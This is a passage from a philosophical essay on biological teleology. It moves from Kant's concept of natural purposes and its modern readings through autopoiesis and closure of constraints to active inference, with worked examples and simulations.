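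In section 76, Kant draws a parallel with the distinction between what is possible and what is actual. We make this distinction because we can think of a thing through concepts without perceiving it. A mind that did not need both concepts and senses would know only actual things and would have no use for the distinction. We can't do without it, but it does not follow that the distinction belongs to things in themselves.

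Since Darwin, the inference from the third step to the conclusion has looked much less secure. On the etiological account, an animal's ancestry explains why it has a heart, without anyone first having an idea of the heart. Kreines replies that this kind of explanation applies to traits that recur over many generations, whereas Kant's conditions concern the parts and the whole of one system. In a single system, a part still cannot be present because of effects it has not yet had.

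The reply shows that natural selection does not satisfy Kant's conditions as Kreines understands them, but not that we need an explanation that does. Someone who learns how selection shaped the blade of grass has at least part of the explanation that Kant thought humans could never have.

### Neither realism nor fiction

A realist about natural purposes thinks organisms really are purposes, whether or not anyone judges them to be. Kant rejects both realist theories he considers. Hylozoism, the view that matter itself is alive, contradicts his conception of matter as essentially lifeless. It is also circular, because it explains organisms by living matter, which we know only from organisms. He prefers theism to hylozoism, but its defenders would first have to prove that mechanism could not produce organisms, which he thinks no one can do.

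Kant is equally critical of those who deny any design in nature. Epicurus attributed organisms to blind chance, which in Kant's view explains nothing, not even why nature seems to us to contain purposes. Spinoza derived everything from the necessity of a single substance. Kant objects that this makes all things parts of one being but does not give them a purpose. If a thing were a purpose merely by being what it is, everything would be a purpose, and the word would no longer distinguish a tree from a stone.

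A natural purpose also differs from a convenient fiction, such as the frictionless surfaces in physics textbooks. We know that no surface is frictionless, and we can add the friction back when it matters. Kant thinks we can't rule out that organisms have an intelligent cause, and that we can't study them without the concept of purpose. He says this principle, though regulative, holds for human judgement just as necessarily as an objective one would. Dennett's intentional stance, by contrast, is a method we adopt when it helps us predict. Teufel's *Kant and Teleology* (2025) places Kant outside the usual options of reducing purposes to ordinary causes, accepting them as a special kind of cause, or dismissing them as fictions.

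### Three readings

The phrase "natural purpose" still looks like a contradiction, because a purpose is something designed and nobody designs natural things. Saying that we regard an organism only *as if* it were designed does not help much until we know how it resembles something designed.

Hannah Ginsborg's solution is to separate purposes from design and connect them with norms. We call natural things unhealthy or malfunctioning, and can do so without supposing that anyone designed them. Her main textual evidence is the phrase "lawfulness of the contingent", which Kant uses for purposiveness in section 76 and in an introduction he never published. She takes it to mean that there are standards for how an organism ought to be. Rachel Zuckert also emphasises the phrase, but thinks it refers to the unity of diverse parts rather than to a norm. Beisbart objects that Ginsborg assembles her solution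 from all over the text, although Kant raises the problem in section 64 and seems to answer it in section 65.

Kreines argues that organisms seem to us to be natural purposes, but we can never know that they are. In a real natural purpose, the parts would have to be present because of their roles in the whole, and only an idea of the whole in some designer's mind could bring that about. Since we can't know whether nature has a designer, we can't know whether there are any natural purposes. On this reading, talk of purposes is indispensable in biology because it directs us to mechanisms, but it explains nothing itself.

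Kreines relies especially on section 74, where Kant says that when we use the concept of a natural purpose we do not know "whether we are judging about something or about nothing". He also cites section 75, where Kant leaves open the possibility that organisms have a mechanical origin. Section 65 is a difficulty for him, because Kant says there that organisms give "objective reality" to the concept of a purpose of nature, which sounds like a claim that natural purposes exist.

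According to Beisbart, someone who judges a tree to be a natural purpose does two things. They assert as fact that its parts produce the whole, and they commit themselves to studying the tree by starting from the whole, as though someone had made the parts with the whole in mind. A biologist takes this approach when they try to find an unfamiliar mammal's heart by looking for whatever circulates the blood, rather than for an organ with a particular shape.

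This reading depends on a sentence in section 65, where Kant says that the idea of the whole determines the parts not as a cause but as "the ground of cognition, for him who is judging it". The idea is therefore in the biologist's mind rather than a maker's. Beisbart acknowledges that Kant never says exactly what the second half of the judgement is, and offers "commitment" as one possible answer.

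Beisbart's reading has the advantage of using the passage where Kant addresses the apparent contradiction, while Kreines makes better sense of the doubts in section 74. The three readings also treat a deformed heart differently. Ginsborg can say that the heart falls short of a standard that applies to it, although no one designed it. For Kreines, we cannot know that the heart was ever there to pump. For Beisbart, the heart's causal relations to the other organs are facts about the animal, but the idea that it is there for the sake of the whole comes from how we study it.

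Biologists and philosophers of biology have taken up Kant in two ways, which Gambarotto and Nahas call heuristic and naturalistic in *Teleology and the Organism*. Those who take the heuristic approach use the idea of purpose as a tool for discovering mechanisms. Those who take the naturalistic approach keep Kant's description of organisms as self-producing wholes, but try to make purpose a legitimate concept of natural science.

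## Can a system's own organisation give it purposes?

Anyone who takes the naturalistic approach has to describe how an organism produces itself without assuming that it has purposes. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, biologists in Santiago, Chile, offered such a description in the early 1970s. They called this self-production autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that build up and break down components. These components continuously regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings.

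Their main example was the living cell. Its metabolism makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the molecules of the metabolism close enough together to react. If the membrane bursts, the metabolism stops, and if the metabolism stops, nothing repairs the membrane.

Maturana and Varela did not at first think this gave cells real purposes. According to Gambarotto and Nahas, they treated purpose as a heuristic idea, and Varela changed his mind after discovering the work of the philosopher Hans Jonas.

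### From self-production to purpose

Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, argue for an "immanent" teleology, meaning that an organism's purposes belong to the organism rather than to a designer or an observer. They combine autopoiesis with Jonas's account of metabolism, roughly as follows:

1. An organism constantly exchanges its matter but remains the same organism, so its identity lies in its organisation.
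2. It maintains this organisation through its own activity.
3. The organisation is precarious. It breaks down unless the activity continues and the surroundings supply what it needs.
4. By producing itself under this threat, the organism affirms its own existence. Maintaining its identity is therefore its basic purpose.
5. This purpose makes some things in its surroundings good for it and others bad. Sucrose is food only because a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to keep going.

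The first three steps describe the chemistry of a bacterium well enough, and the fifth is plausible if we accept the fourth. But the fourth step moves from what an organism does to what its activity is for. The stick held against a rock by its own backwash is precarious too. An organism depends on its own activity far more than the stick does, since it would not exist without that activity, but it is not obvious why greater dependence should amount to having a purpose.

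Weber and Varela support the fourth step by appealing to experience. We are living beings before we are scientists, and we know first-hand what it is like to want to go on existing. Jonas thought this lets us recognise the same striving in other organisms, even bacteria that swim away from a harmful chemical.

Our own experience is good evidence that people have purposes. But extending that conclusion to bacteria relies on an analogy, and Kant had already allowed such analogies while denying that they tell us what organisms really are. To answer Kant, Weber and Varela need another reason to think that a bacterium resembles us in having purposes, and not just in moving away from things that would destroy it.

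They also claim that even the simplest organism has a subjective point of view, which arises with the circle of metabolism and membrane, though they accept that a biochemist can describe that circle entirely from the outside. The definition of autopoiesis doesn't imply this claim. Someone could accept the definition, and even accept that cells have purposes, but still doubt that a cell experiences anything.

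### Structures that rebuild one another

Many natural processes form cycles, as when water evaporates from the sea, falls as rain and runs back. Montévil and Mossio (2015) argue in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* that autopoiesis does not explain how the cycle in a cell differs from cycles like this. They distinguish the processes in a cell from the structures that channel them, which they call constraints.

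In a cannon, burning gunpowder releases energy in all directions, and the barrel constrains it so that it pushes the ball. Building that constraint also takes work, which people have to do. The biologist Stuart Kauffman, whose example this is, proposed that an organism instead uses the work it does to build the constraints that make that work possible.

Montévil and Mossio define a constraint relative to a process and a time scale. If A turns into B, then C is a constraint on that process when two things are true:

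- *C makes a difference.* A turns into B differently under the influence of C than it would without it.
- *C stays the same.* The features of C that make the difference do not change over the time the process takes.

Blood vessels are a constraint on the movement of oxygen. They carry it close to every cell and keep their shape while it travels. Without them, it would only diffuse. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up. It changes briefly when it binds to a molecule but returns to its original form by the end of the reaction. Over much longer periods it decays, and the cell has to replace it.

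One constraint depends on another if the second channels a process that makes or repairs the first. For example, an enzyme depends on ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, and on messenger RNA, which fixes the order of the protein's parts. Closure of constraints occurs when such dependences are mutual, so that the constraints maintain one another. Here is a simplified version for a bacterium:

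| Structure | Process it channels | What rebuilds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ribosome | Joining amino acids into proteins | Assembly from proteins made by older ribosomes and RNA made by RNA polymerase |
| RNA polymerase | Joining nucleotides into RNA | Protein assembly by ribosomes |
| Lipid-making enzymes | Turning small molecules into lipids | Protein assembly by ribosomes |
| Membrane | Movement of molecules into and out of the cell | Lipid production by enzymes and protein assembly by ribosomes |

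In the shortest circle, ribosomes build RNA polymerase, and RNA polymerase makes the RNA that new ribosomes contain. A cell that lost all of either could not replace the other when it wore out. The membrane is part of a longer circle, in which ribosomes and enzymes build the membrane and it keeps them from drifting apart.

Sugar and amino acids are not part of these circles, since the cell uses them up. A cell is therefore open to matter and energy but closed with respect to its constraints. The ball in the bowl has no such closure, because the ball does nothing to maintain the bowl that channels its movement.

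### Functions and failures

*An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) uses closure to define function. On this account, the lipid-making enzymes have the function of making lipids because lipids help to maintain the cell, which keeps making the enzymes. This resembles Wright's account, but it explains functions by how the organism works now rather than by its history. A bacterium that came together by chance would therefore have functions as soon as its parts began to maintain one another.

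Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, go further and argue that biological organisation is inherently teleological. Unlike an attractor alone, closure gives us a reason to call some outcomes failures. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, point out that the liver, lungs and other organs depend on the heart to pump at a certain rate. A heart that beats too weakly therefore falls short of what the rest of the body needs.

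Total failure is harder to explain. When a heart stops for good, the other organs still need blood for a few minutes, so we can say the heart is failing to supply them. After that, the organisation that set the standard is gone. On Millikan's account, by contrast, a dead animal's heart still has the function of pumping blood because of its ancestry.

### How much does a flame maintain?

People who hold this view have long disagreed about whether a candle flame is teleological. Gambarotto and Nahas report that in 2015 Moreno and Mossio counted every self-maintaining process, including a flame, as a simple teleological system. Two years later Mossio and Bich were less sure, because external conditions may maintain the flame, rather than the flame maintaining itself.

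We can see why by looking for the flame's constraints. The wick channels melted wax upwards, but the flame did not make the wick and gradually burns it away. The flame does maintain a current of air. Hot gas rises, fresh air flows in below, and the oxygen keeps the flame burning. But this circle is very short, and the flame has no set of different structures that help to rebuild one another, as ribosomes and RNA polymerase do.

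A flame has a purpose at most in the limited sense that its burning helps it keep burning. We could loosely say that the flame's air current has a "function", but whoever made the candle set up most of the conditions that keep it alight.

### From self-maintenance to agency

A cell might have purposes without ever acting. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) give three conditions that they think are together necessary and sufficient for agency.

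The first is individuality. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, rather than rely on an observer to draw the boundary. It does so if it is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated.

The second, interactional asymmetry, means that the system is an active source of its interaction with the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird acts even though the wind does most of the work. They also considered statistical measures of influence. Those would struggle to separate someone diving off a cliff from someone falling off it, because the two differ only for a split second. Instead, they require that the system sometimes changes the conditions of the interaction:

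dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat system and environment alike. In the third, the system's own state changes p, one part of Q, during some period T. For example, a diver who pushes off with their legs goes from standing on solid ground to falling freely under gravity. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their account is incomplete.

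The third condition is normativity. The system must regulate the interaction according to a norm that comes from its own organisation, so that it can succeed or fail by that norm. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person, but they serve no such norm, so they are not actions. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth satisfies one of the kitten's own norms, but the mother is the one acting.

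Barandiaran and colleagues do not classify thermostats or flames, but we can apply their conditions to both. A thermostat changes the conditions of its interaction with the room by switching the heater on and off. But it fails the individuality condition, because its parts do not maintain one another and will sit unused for years without deteriorating. It also fails the normativity condition, because the householder sets its norm.

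A candle flame has some claim to individuality, because melting, vaporising and burning each depend on the others to continue. It may also have a minimal norm, since some conditions would put it out. But it does not regulate anything according to that norm. When the flame weakens, it produces less heat and draws in less air, although it would need to draw in more to compensate. If it recovers after a draught, that is because the wax and wick are still in place.

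Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent because its metabolism maintains its membrane, it changes how often it tumbles, and moving towards food helps it to survive. However, they mean only a bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism. Elsewhere they say that a subsystem acts as an external constraint if it has a fixed norm and is insensitive to the rest of the organism. *Escherichia coli* is therefore a less simple example than it looks, because its sensing system restores its own resting activity and the cell also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. How far its swimming counts as action in their sense depends on how much the state of the whole cell affects it.

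### Chemistry that maintains itself

A dish could contain two kinds of molecule, A and B, that both slowly decay. A speeds up the formation of B from simpler ingredients, and B speeds up the formation of A. Chemists call such a set autocatalytic. Each molecule survives the reaction it speeds up, so it is a constraint on that reaction, and each depends on the other for its replacement. This looks like closure of constraints, but few people would say the dish contains a purpose.

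Justin Garson has similarly argued that closure applies to many simple systems that are plainly not alive. One reply is to accept the result, since a scientific theory of organisation need not agree with our intuitions about every case. The system in the dish could have purposes in an even weaker sense than the flame does. Montévil and Mossio leave open whether closure is sufficient for life and whether some complex chemical systems have it. Mossio and Bich think closure outside biology is highly unlikely. If they are right, such cases would be rare, but they could still have purposes.

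Another reply is to add requirements, such as a membrane or a division of labour among many constraints. Requiring a membrane would exclude the dish, but it is hard to see why enclosing A and B in one should give them a purpose. Requiring a system to regulate its interactions is easier to justify, because a system that responds to threats does something that the molecules in the dish do not. But this is a better reason to deny that the dish is an agent than to deny that it has any purpose.

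We may also be able to describe one system in several ways, only some of which show closure. Gambarotto and Nahas take this worry from Cusimano and Sterner, who argue that scientists with different questions can use equally valid models of the same system. Montévil and Mossio could reply that, once we have chosen a process and a time scale, whether an enzyme survives the reaction is a matter of fact. That seems right for a single constraint, but we still have some freedom to choose which processes to include, and so where the system ends. Theorists also haven't settled on one definition of closure, according to the encyclopedia entry *Closure, causal*.

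### Who benefits?

If someone dilutes the dish until the reactions stop, A and B will disappear, but it is hard to say whom this has harmed. The same question arises for a cell. We can use closure to identify what the cell needs to continue, but that does not yet show that continuing is good for the cell.

Barandiaran and colleagues, following Jonas, partly answer this. If an observer always had to decide what counts as one system, something would also have to decide what counts as one observer, and so on without end. At least some systems must therefore have an identity of their own, and closure plausibly explains how they get it. This identifies which system would benefit if anything did. But having an identity is not the same as having an interest in keeping it, and Weber and Varela derive that interest only by treating self-production as self-affirmation.

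In *Normativity, Autonomy, and Agency*, Moss (2024) asks whether norms can begin with the living cell, or whether a consistent naturalist must trace them back to lifeless matter. The dish example makes it harder to say that norms begin with the cell, because if mutual maintenance is enough to create a norm, simple chemistry may already have the beginnings of one. If it isn't enough, defenders of closure have to say what else is needed.

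### Agency or just function?

In *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, the philosopher Hugh Desmond offers another reason for scepticism. He argues that goal-based accounts cannot adequately separate agency from function. He writes an organism's behaviour as B = f(Γ), where Γ stands for everything it senses. If natural selection produced f, it has already fixed what the organism will do in each situation, much as engineers have fixed what a robot lawnmower will do. Desmond thinks the same argument applies to self-maintenance, because selection could have shaped each behaviour that keeps an organism alive.

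Defenders of the organisational view can point out that a lawnmower does not rebuild its motor by mowing, or even by returning to its charger. They can also distinguish a mechanism's origin from what maintains it now. Selection explains why bacteria have chemotaxis, while each bacterium's own activity keeps the machinery working. These replies explain how a bacterium differs from a lawnmower, but they don't show that the bacterium has any more control over what it does next.

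Desmond instead treats agency as a kind of deliberation. In his example, a lion approaches a grazing gazelle. Selection has given the gazelle one mechanism for feeding and another for fleeing, but may not have given it a rule for this exact situation. When one goal prevails, Desmond says the gazelle itself has resolved the conflict. He compares this to symmetry breaking in physics, where a system ends up in one of several states that were equally likely at the start.

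A rock balanced on a ridge also falls one way or the other. Desmond excludes it because Newton's laws already determine how it will respond to a push, whereas selection has not already determined what the gazelle will do. But the gazelle's two mechanisms also obey physical laws, and whichever becomes more active will determine what it does. Desmond accepts this, and says that what matters is whether selection or the organism better explains the result. His account therefore narrows down the behaviour that might count as agency, but it does not identify anything in the gazelle, apart from the competing mechanisms, that makes the decision.

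### Is purpose an explanation, or something to explain?

*With Kant, Beyond Kant* describes two ways to treat purposes as natural. Enactivists, who hold that cognition arises from a living being's interaction with its world, are among those who take purpose as basic. In their view, mechanistic explanations of life already presuppose purposes, so there is no need to derive purposes from mechanisms. Proponents of the organisational approach instead try to explain purpose in terms of closure.

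Taking purpose as basic avoids the difficult step from self-production to purpose. But it gives a sceptic little reason to accept that bacteria have purposes, and it doesn't explain how purposes first arose from lifeless matter. The organisational approach addresses both problems, and its explanation is easier to check because biologists can find out which structures rebuild which others. It is still unclear whether the approach explains purpose or only self-maintenance.

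Kant's two conditions make this doubt more precise. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* argues that the organisational approach relies on mutual production alone and drops the idea of a whole that guides the parts. For Kant, mutual production was purposive only because it seemed to presuppose such an idea. Without that idea, he might have called a cell just a very complicated mechanism. A defender of the organisational approach has to reply that a natural purpose is a mechanism of this particular kind.

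This reply is reasonable about goals. A householder can change a thermostat's goal by turning a dial, but sugar stops mattering to a bacterium only if the bacterium changes how it maintains itself. When a system holds several quantities steady, closure also gives us a reason to pick out one as its goal, because only some of them affect whether the system's constraints survive.

### Goals without intentions

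The argument from closure does not require a bacterium to represent sugar, or its own survival, as an outcome. Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for simple cases, and say that separating goals from intentions, desires and plans would require more elaborate forms of agency. They also note that a bacterium detects only a series of rising and falling concentrations. It has no access to its own movement through space, so it cannot represent the sugar as a place to go.

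Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* contrasts this enactivist conception of agency with the one based on intention. She argues that only the enactivist conception can show that groups, or people combined with machines, are autonomous agents. If she is right, a system could meet all three conditions for agency without having any intentions.

Barandiaran and Rama come closer to intention by asking what a single goal-directed act involves. The act has to start in relation to a goal, adapt to disturbances along the way, and end sensibly, through success or giving up, unless the agent has reason to persist. A bacterium can adapt its swimming, but reaching the sugar does not complete anything, and the bacterium keeps running and tumbling.

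Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget observed in infants. An infant repeatedly finds a toy in one place, A, then watches someone hide it in another, B, but still reaches for A. They explain the mistake as a lack of coordination between the infant's goals and its established patterns of looking and reaching, and they describe a goal as a temporary attractor in this activity. That could explain why the infant keeps reaching for A, but to call the reach intentional in the usual sense, we would also need to know whether anything in the infant represents getting the toy.

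## How does active inference describe action and intention?

Active inference is a mathematical theory of how a system could represent an outcome, such as getting a toy, and use that representation to guide action. In this theory, perception and action are two ways for a system to keep a quantity called free energy low under a model of its surroundings. The theory is part of the free energy principle, a broader proposal by the neuroscientist Karl Friston that we can describe anything that lasts as a distinct thing in these terms.

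In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask what things must do if they exist, whereas many theories in biology describe what things must do to exist. They compare the principle to the principle of least action in physics, which does not explain how to throw a ball. They say the principle cannot be falsified as mathematics, although a specific model of a particular system can be. Following the derivation in order therefore helps to show where words such as "belief" and "preference" come in.

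### From noise to surprisal

The derivation starts with a system whose state x changes partly by rule and partly at random:

dx/dt = f(x) + random fluctuations

For example, for the particle with two wells, f is the downhill pull of the landscape. In the long run, a system in a steady state spends a fixed share of its time near each state, and these shares define a probability density, p(x). The surprisal of a state is −ln p(x), so rarer states have higher surprisal.

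For the particle, p(x) is the Boltzmann distribution, so its surprisal is V(x)/D plus a constant. Moving downhill in V(x) is therefore the same as moving towards lower surprisal, and describing the motion in terms of surprisal adds nothing to the physics.

Many lasting systems also circulate. Friston and colleagues divide f into a flow towards lower surprisal and a flow among states of equal surprisal, plus a correction term. The circulating flow keeps the system changing without making its state any less typical, much as oil keeps circulating in a convection cell.

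### Inside, outside and the blanket

The next step is to sort the variables that make up x into four groups, according to what directly affects them. A bacterium might be divided roughly like this:

| States | What directly affects them | In a bacterium |
|---|---|---|
| External, η | External, sensory and active states | Sugar in the surrounding water |
| Sensory, s | External, sensory and active states | Sugar molecules bound to the receptors |
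| Active, a | Sensory, active and internal states | Motors that turn the filaments it swims with |
| Internal, μ | Sensory, active and internal states | Signalling proteins and methyl groups |

The sensory and active states together form a Markov blanket, b. Inside and outside affect each other only through it. Under some further conditions on the dynamics, this means that once we know the state of the blanket, the internal state tells us nothing more about the outside:

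p(η | b, μ) = p(η | b)

This condition concerns probabilities rather than membranes, and critics dispute how many real systems satisfy it. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which it holds even though the internal and external variables affect each other directly.

Even if we don't know the state of the blanket, we can still infer a lot about the outside from the inside. For example, the activity of a bacterium's CheA enzyme drops for a few seconds after a sudden increase in sugar, so someone who could observe only CheA's activity could make a reasonable guess about the sugar.

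Da Costa and colleagues turn this correlation into a map, σ. For each state of the blanket, σ converts the average internal state into the average external state. This works as long as no average internal state goes with two different external averages. They then associate each internal state μ with a normal distribution (a bell curve) over external states η, with mean σ(μ). This distribution, q(η), is the system's "belief" about the outside.

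### Free energy

Free energy combines the quality of the belief with the surprisal of the blanket:

F = E_q[ln q(η) − ln p(η, b)] = KL(q || p(η | b)) − ln p(b)

E_q means the average over the belief q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p(η | b), the best possible belief given the blanket. KL is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise, so F is never less than the surprisal of the blanket. Da Costa and colleagues use the surprisal of the blanket and internal states together, but the reasoning is similar.

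In active inference, a system can lower its free energy, F, in two ways. Perception changes the internal states, which can bring the system's belief closer to the best one. Action changes the active states, which can bring the blanket into a more common state. For example, someone who feels cold can conclude that a window is open, or get up and close it.

Da Costa and colleagues prove that, when all the variables have a joint normal distribution, the average internal and active states for a given sensory state minimise free energy. This is not very surprising, because the average of a normal distribution is also its most probable value, and low surprisal means high probability. The map from internal states to beliefs is also defined so that the average internal state is assigned the best belief. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, say that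 the theory formalises a truism: "on average, systems will do what it is that they do on average".

### A small example

Let η be the difference between today's temperature and the usual one, normally distributed and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A sensor reads s, which is η plus noise of variance 1. There are no active states, so the blanket consists only of s.

Since η and the noise have the same variance, on average half of any reading s is due to η. The best belief therefore has mean s/2 and variance 1/2. If the sensor reads 2, the belief has mean 1.

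If the average internal state is ks, where k is any nonzero number, dividing it by 2k gives s/2, the mean of the belief. For example, if s = 2 and k = 3, the average internal state is 6, and dividing by 6 gives 1. If s is still 2 but k = −1/2, the average internal state is −1, and dividing by −1 also gives 1. The map fails only if k = 0, because the average internal state then does not depend on the sensor.

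If m is the mean of the belief and its variance stays at 1/2, the free energy is

F = (m − s/2)² + s²/4 + 1.27

With a reading of s = 2 and a belief with mean m = 1, F is 2.27. If k = 3 and a random fluctuation takes the internal state to 9 instead of 6, the map gives a belief with mean 1.5, and F rises to 2.52. If something then brought the reading back to 0, and the belief's mean also fell to 0, F would fall to its minimum of 1.27.

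The temperature, the reading and the internal state vary together, and we could measure k. These are facts about the system and its surroundings. The map adds the division by 2k, the interpretation of the result as the mean of a belief, and the belief's shape and variance of 1/2. No part of the internal state has to correspond to that variance.

The 2 in 2k also depends on the sensor's noise rather than on the inside. If the noise had variance 3 instead of 1, the best estimate of η would be s/4, so we would have to divide the same internal state by 4k. The inside could work as before, but the map would assign it a different belief, which would again be correct on average. A person who hasn't noticed that their thermometer has become less reliable will keep trusting it too much, but a system whose beliefs come from this map cannot make that mistake, because we redraw the map when the sensor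 changes.

The length of a metal rod could serve as the internal state, since metal expands as it warms. In this sense, the rod has beliefs about the weather. Ramstead and colleagues similarly accept that, on one reading, anything coupled to something else models it in a "very trivial sense". In a 2025 revision, they suggest that "estimator" may be a better word than "belief", which has other associations for philosophers.

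### Typical states as preferences

Da Costa and colleagues similarly interpret the steady state as the agent's preferences or goal, so the system "prefers" the states it usually occupies.

Da Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of two external, one sensory, one active and two internal variables, all subject to noise. They started the system from an improbable sensory value. The active and sensory variables then moved in opposite directions, in oscillations that died away towards zero. The active variable appeared to be correcting an error, as an engineer's controller would. They attribute this pattern to the circulating part of the flow, which can also make the average free energy rise for a while before it falls.

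The thesis *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) gives a simple explanation of such results. If a system with a blanket has a steady state, its states will look as if they are responding to disturbances in order to recover that steady state. A marble in a bowl looks like that too, so defining preferences by what is typical has the same weakness as defining goals by attractors. For example, a prisoner is nearly always in a cell, but we would not normally take this as evidence that the prisoner wants to be there.

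### Inert, conservative and strange particles

A system's internal connections might tell us more than its steady state does. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, use them to help classify "particles", their term for anything with internal states and a blanket, whatever its size. They calculate the probabilities of whole paths through time, so they do not need to assume a steady state. They draw three distinctions:

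- *Inert or active.* An active particle has active states. An inert particle has none, so nothing inside it can affect its surroundings. Friston and colleagues mention the interior of a black hole, and say that we could never know whether such a thing minimised free energy.
- *Dissipative or conservative.* Random fluctuations affect the path of a dissipative particle. In a conservative particle they are negligible, so it always takes the most probable path.
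- *Ordinary or strange.* In an ordinary particle, active states can affect internal states directly. In a strange particle, they can do so only through their effects on the senses or the outside world.

By definition, a conservative particle is also active, and a strange particle is also conservative.

Friston and colleagues show that, for a conservative particle, the surprisal of a path through its internal and active states equals expected free energy. Expected free energy is the expected surprisal of the particle's sensations minus the information they are expected to provide about the outside. The particle's most probable behaviour therefore looks like curiosity combined with a search for typical sensations.

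Friston and colleagues simulated eye movements driven by curiosity alone. The simulated agent had three hypotheses about a picture, which could be an upright, an inverted or a rotated face. It had no preferences about what it saw, and it looked wherever it expected to learn most. Over eight eye movements, it became more confident about what it was seeing. A place it had just looked at became less attractive, because it would learn little by looking there again.

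Large objects tend to be conservative because their fluctuations average out. A single bacterium is not obviously conservative, because its direction after a tumble is mostly random, though the average behaviour of many bacteria might be.

Strange particles are meant to resemble agents. Their actions do not directly affect their internal states, so those states can carry information about the actions only through the senses. The map therefore assigns the particle beliefs about its own actions as well as about the outside world. The particle appears to infer what it is doing, and Friston and colleagues present this as apparent autonomy or agency.

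Friston and colleagues give the example of a fish that, to an observer, seems to search for food. In the model, the fish's "belief" is that the water happens to carry it so that food reaches its mouth, and its movements make this belief true. The fish does not represent itself as acting. Friston and colleagues suggest that recognising one's own agency would require a more complicated model, with beliefs about how uncertain one's beliefs are.

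A missing connection is an odd basis for agency, because an ordinary thermostat lacks the same connection as a strange particle. Its switch affects its sensor only through the heater and the air in the room. Friston and colleagues could reply that a thermostat has too few internal states to represent much. They do say that a thermostat, with only one degree of freedom, shows at most a weak sort of "sentient behaviour", meaning behaviour that rests on inference. If so, the complexity of the internal model matters at least as much as the missing connection.

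### Reacting, predicting and intending

A later paper puts more weight on what the model contains. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, distinguish three kinds of behaviour:

- *Reactive behaviour* responds to a stimulus or maintains a set point without predicting what will happen next. A thermostat does this, and so does a program that looks up the best action for each situation in a table.
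- *Sentient behaviour* depends on a model that predicts the sensory consequences of different actions. Insects might be capable of it.
- *Intentional behaviour* also aims at a particular end state, which may be many steps away. Mammals might be capable of it.

Here a thermostat no longer counts as even weakly sentient. Both papers use "sentient" as a technical term that does not mean a system feels anything. Friston and colleagues leave open whether a similar theory could explain subjective experience.

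To behave sentiently, an agent compares policies. A policy says what to do after each history of inputs, but in most of these simulations it amounts to a choice of the next action. If we leave out what the agent might learn about the model itself, each policy's expected free energy is

G = risk + ambiguity = expected cost − expected information gain

Risk is the divergence between the outcomes the model predicts and those the agent prefers. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the outcomes would be even if the agent knew the state of the world. Expected cost is the average of −ln p, where p is now the probability of an outcome under the agent's preferences. The agent chooses each policy with probability proportional to exp(−G).

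Suppose an animal must choose between two bushes. Its preferences assign a probability of 0.8 to finding berries and 0.2 to finding none. The left bush certainly has berries. The right bush has them with probability 1/2, and the animal will find out when it gets there.

The left bush has an expected cost of −ln 0.8 = 0.223 and provides no information, so G = 0.223. The right bush has a higher expected cost, 0.916, but going there shows the animal which of two equally likely possibilities is true. That information is worth ln 2 = 0.693, so G is again 0.223. The animal would choose each bush half the time, because the information gained at the right bush exactly offsets the greater risk of going hungry. If the preference for berries rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the animal would go to the left bush 60% of the time.

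The rule for choosing has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, with G in place of V/D. Unlike the particle, which was unaffected by the depth of the well it was not in, this kind of agent evaluates its alternatives by calculating G for both bushes before it visits either.

### Planning backwards from an intended state

An agent that looks only a step or two ahead can still miss a goal that requires a long series of moves. Friston and colleagues' solution, which they call inductive planning, is to start from the goal:

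1. Mark one state in the model as the intended state.
2. Find every state from which the agent could reach it in one move.
3. Find every state from which the agent could reach one of those, and continue until the current state is included.
4. Add a large cost to any action that leads to a state from which the agent could no longer arrive on schedule.
5. Choose an action, and repeat.

This takes very little time because the computer only has to keep track of which moves are possible. The intended state also differs from a preference because it is a hidden state of the world that the agent has to infer, while preferences in this model apply to what the agent observes along the way.

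This kind of planning requires a precise model of which states lead to which. Friston and colleagues conclude that a baby, by definition, could not act intentionally, because it has no such model. This would rule out intentional action by Piaget's infant, but also by someone who has a clear aim and little idea of how to achieve it, such as a person lost in a wood who intends to get home.

### Pong, a maze and the Tower of Hanoi

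Friston and colleagues tested these ideas in three sets of simulations. The first was modelled on an experiment with living neurons. A ball bounced diagonally around a box 5 units wide and 6 high, and an agent could move a paddle left or right or keep it still. The agent had 30 on-off inputs, one for each position in the box. At the start, its model did not specify how any state of the game would look, or that the agent could control the paddle. Whenever the agent missed the ball, it received random input.

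The agent missed the ball for about the first 150 time steps of a 512-step run (about two minutes of simulated time). It then began to return the ball, in rallies of up to seven hits. It had learned that missing the ball led to unpredictable input. Such states are ambiguous, so actions leading to them had a high expected free energy, and the agent avoided those actions.

In a box 8 units wide and 4 high, the agent had to move the paddle earlier. Learning took about twice as long, and rallies reached only four hits. Friston and colleagues then marked the states in which the paddle hits the ball as intended states. With backward planning, the agent produced rallies of four to six hits after about a minute and played fluently after about three minutes.

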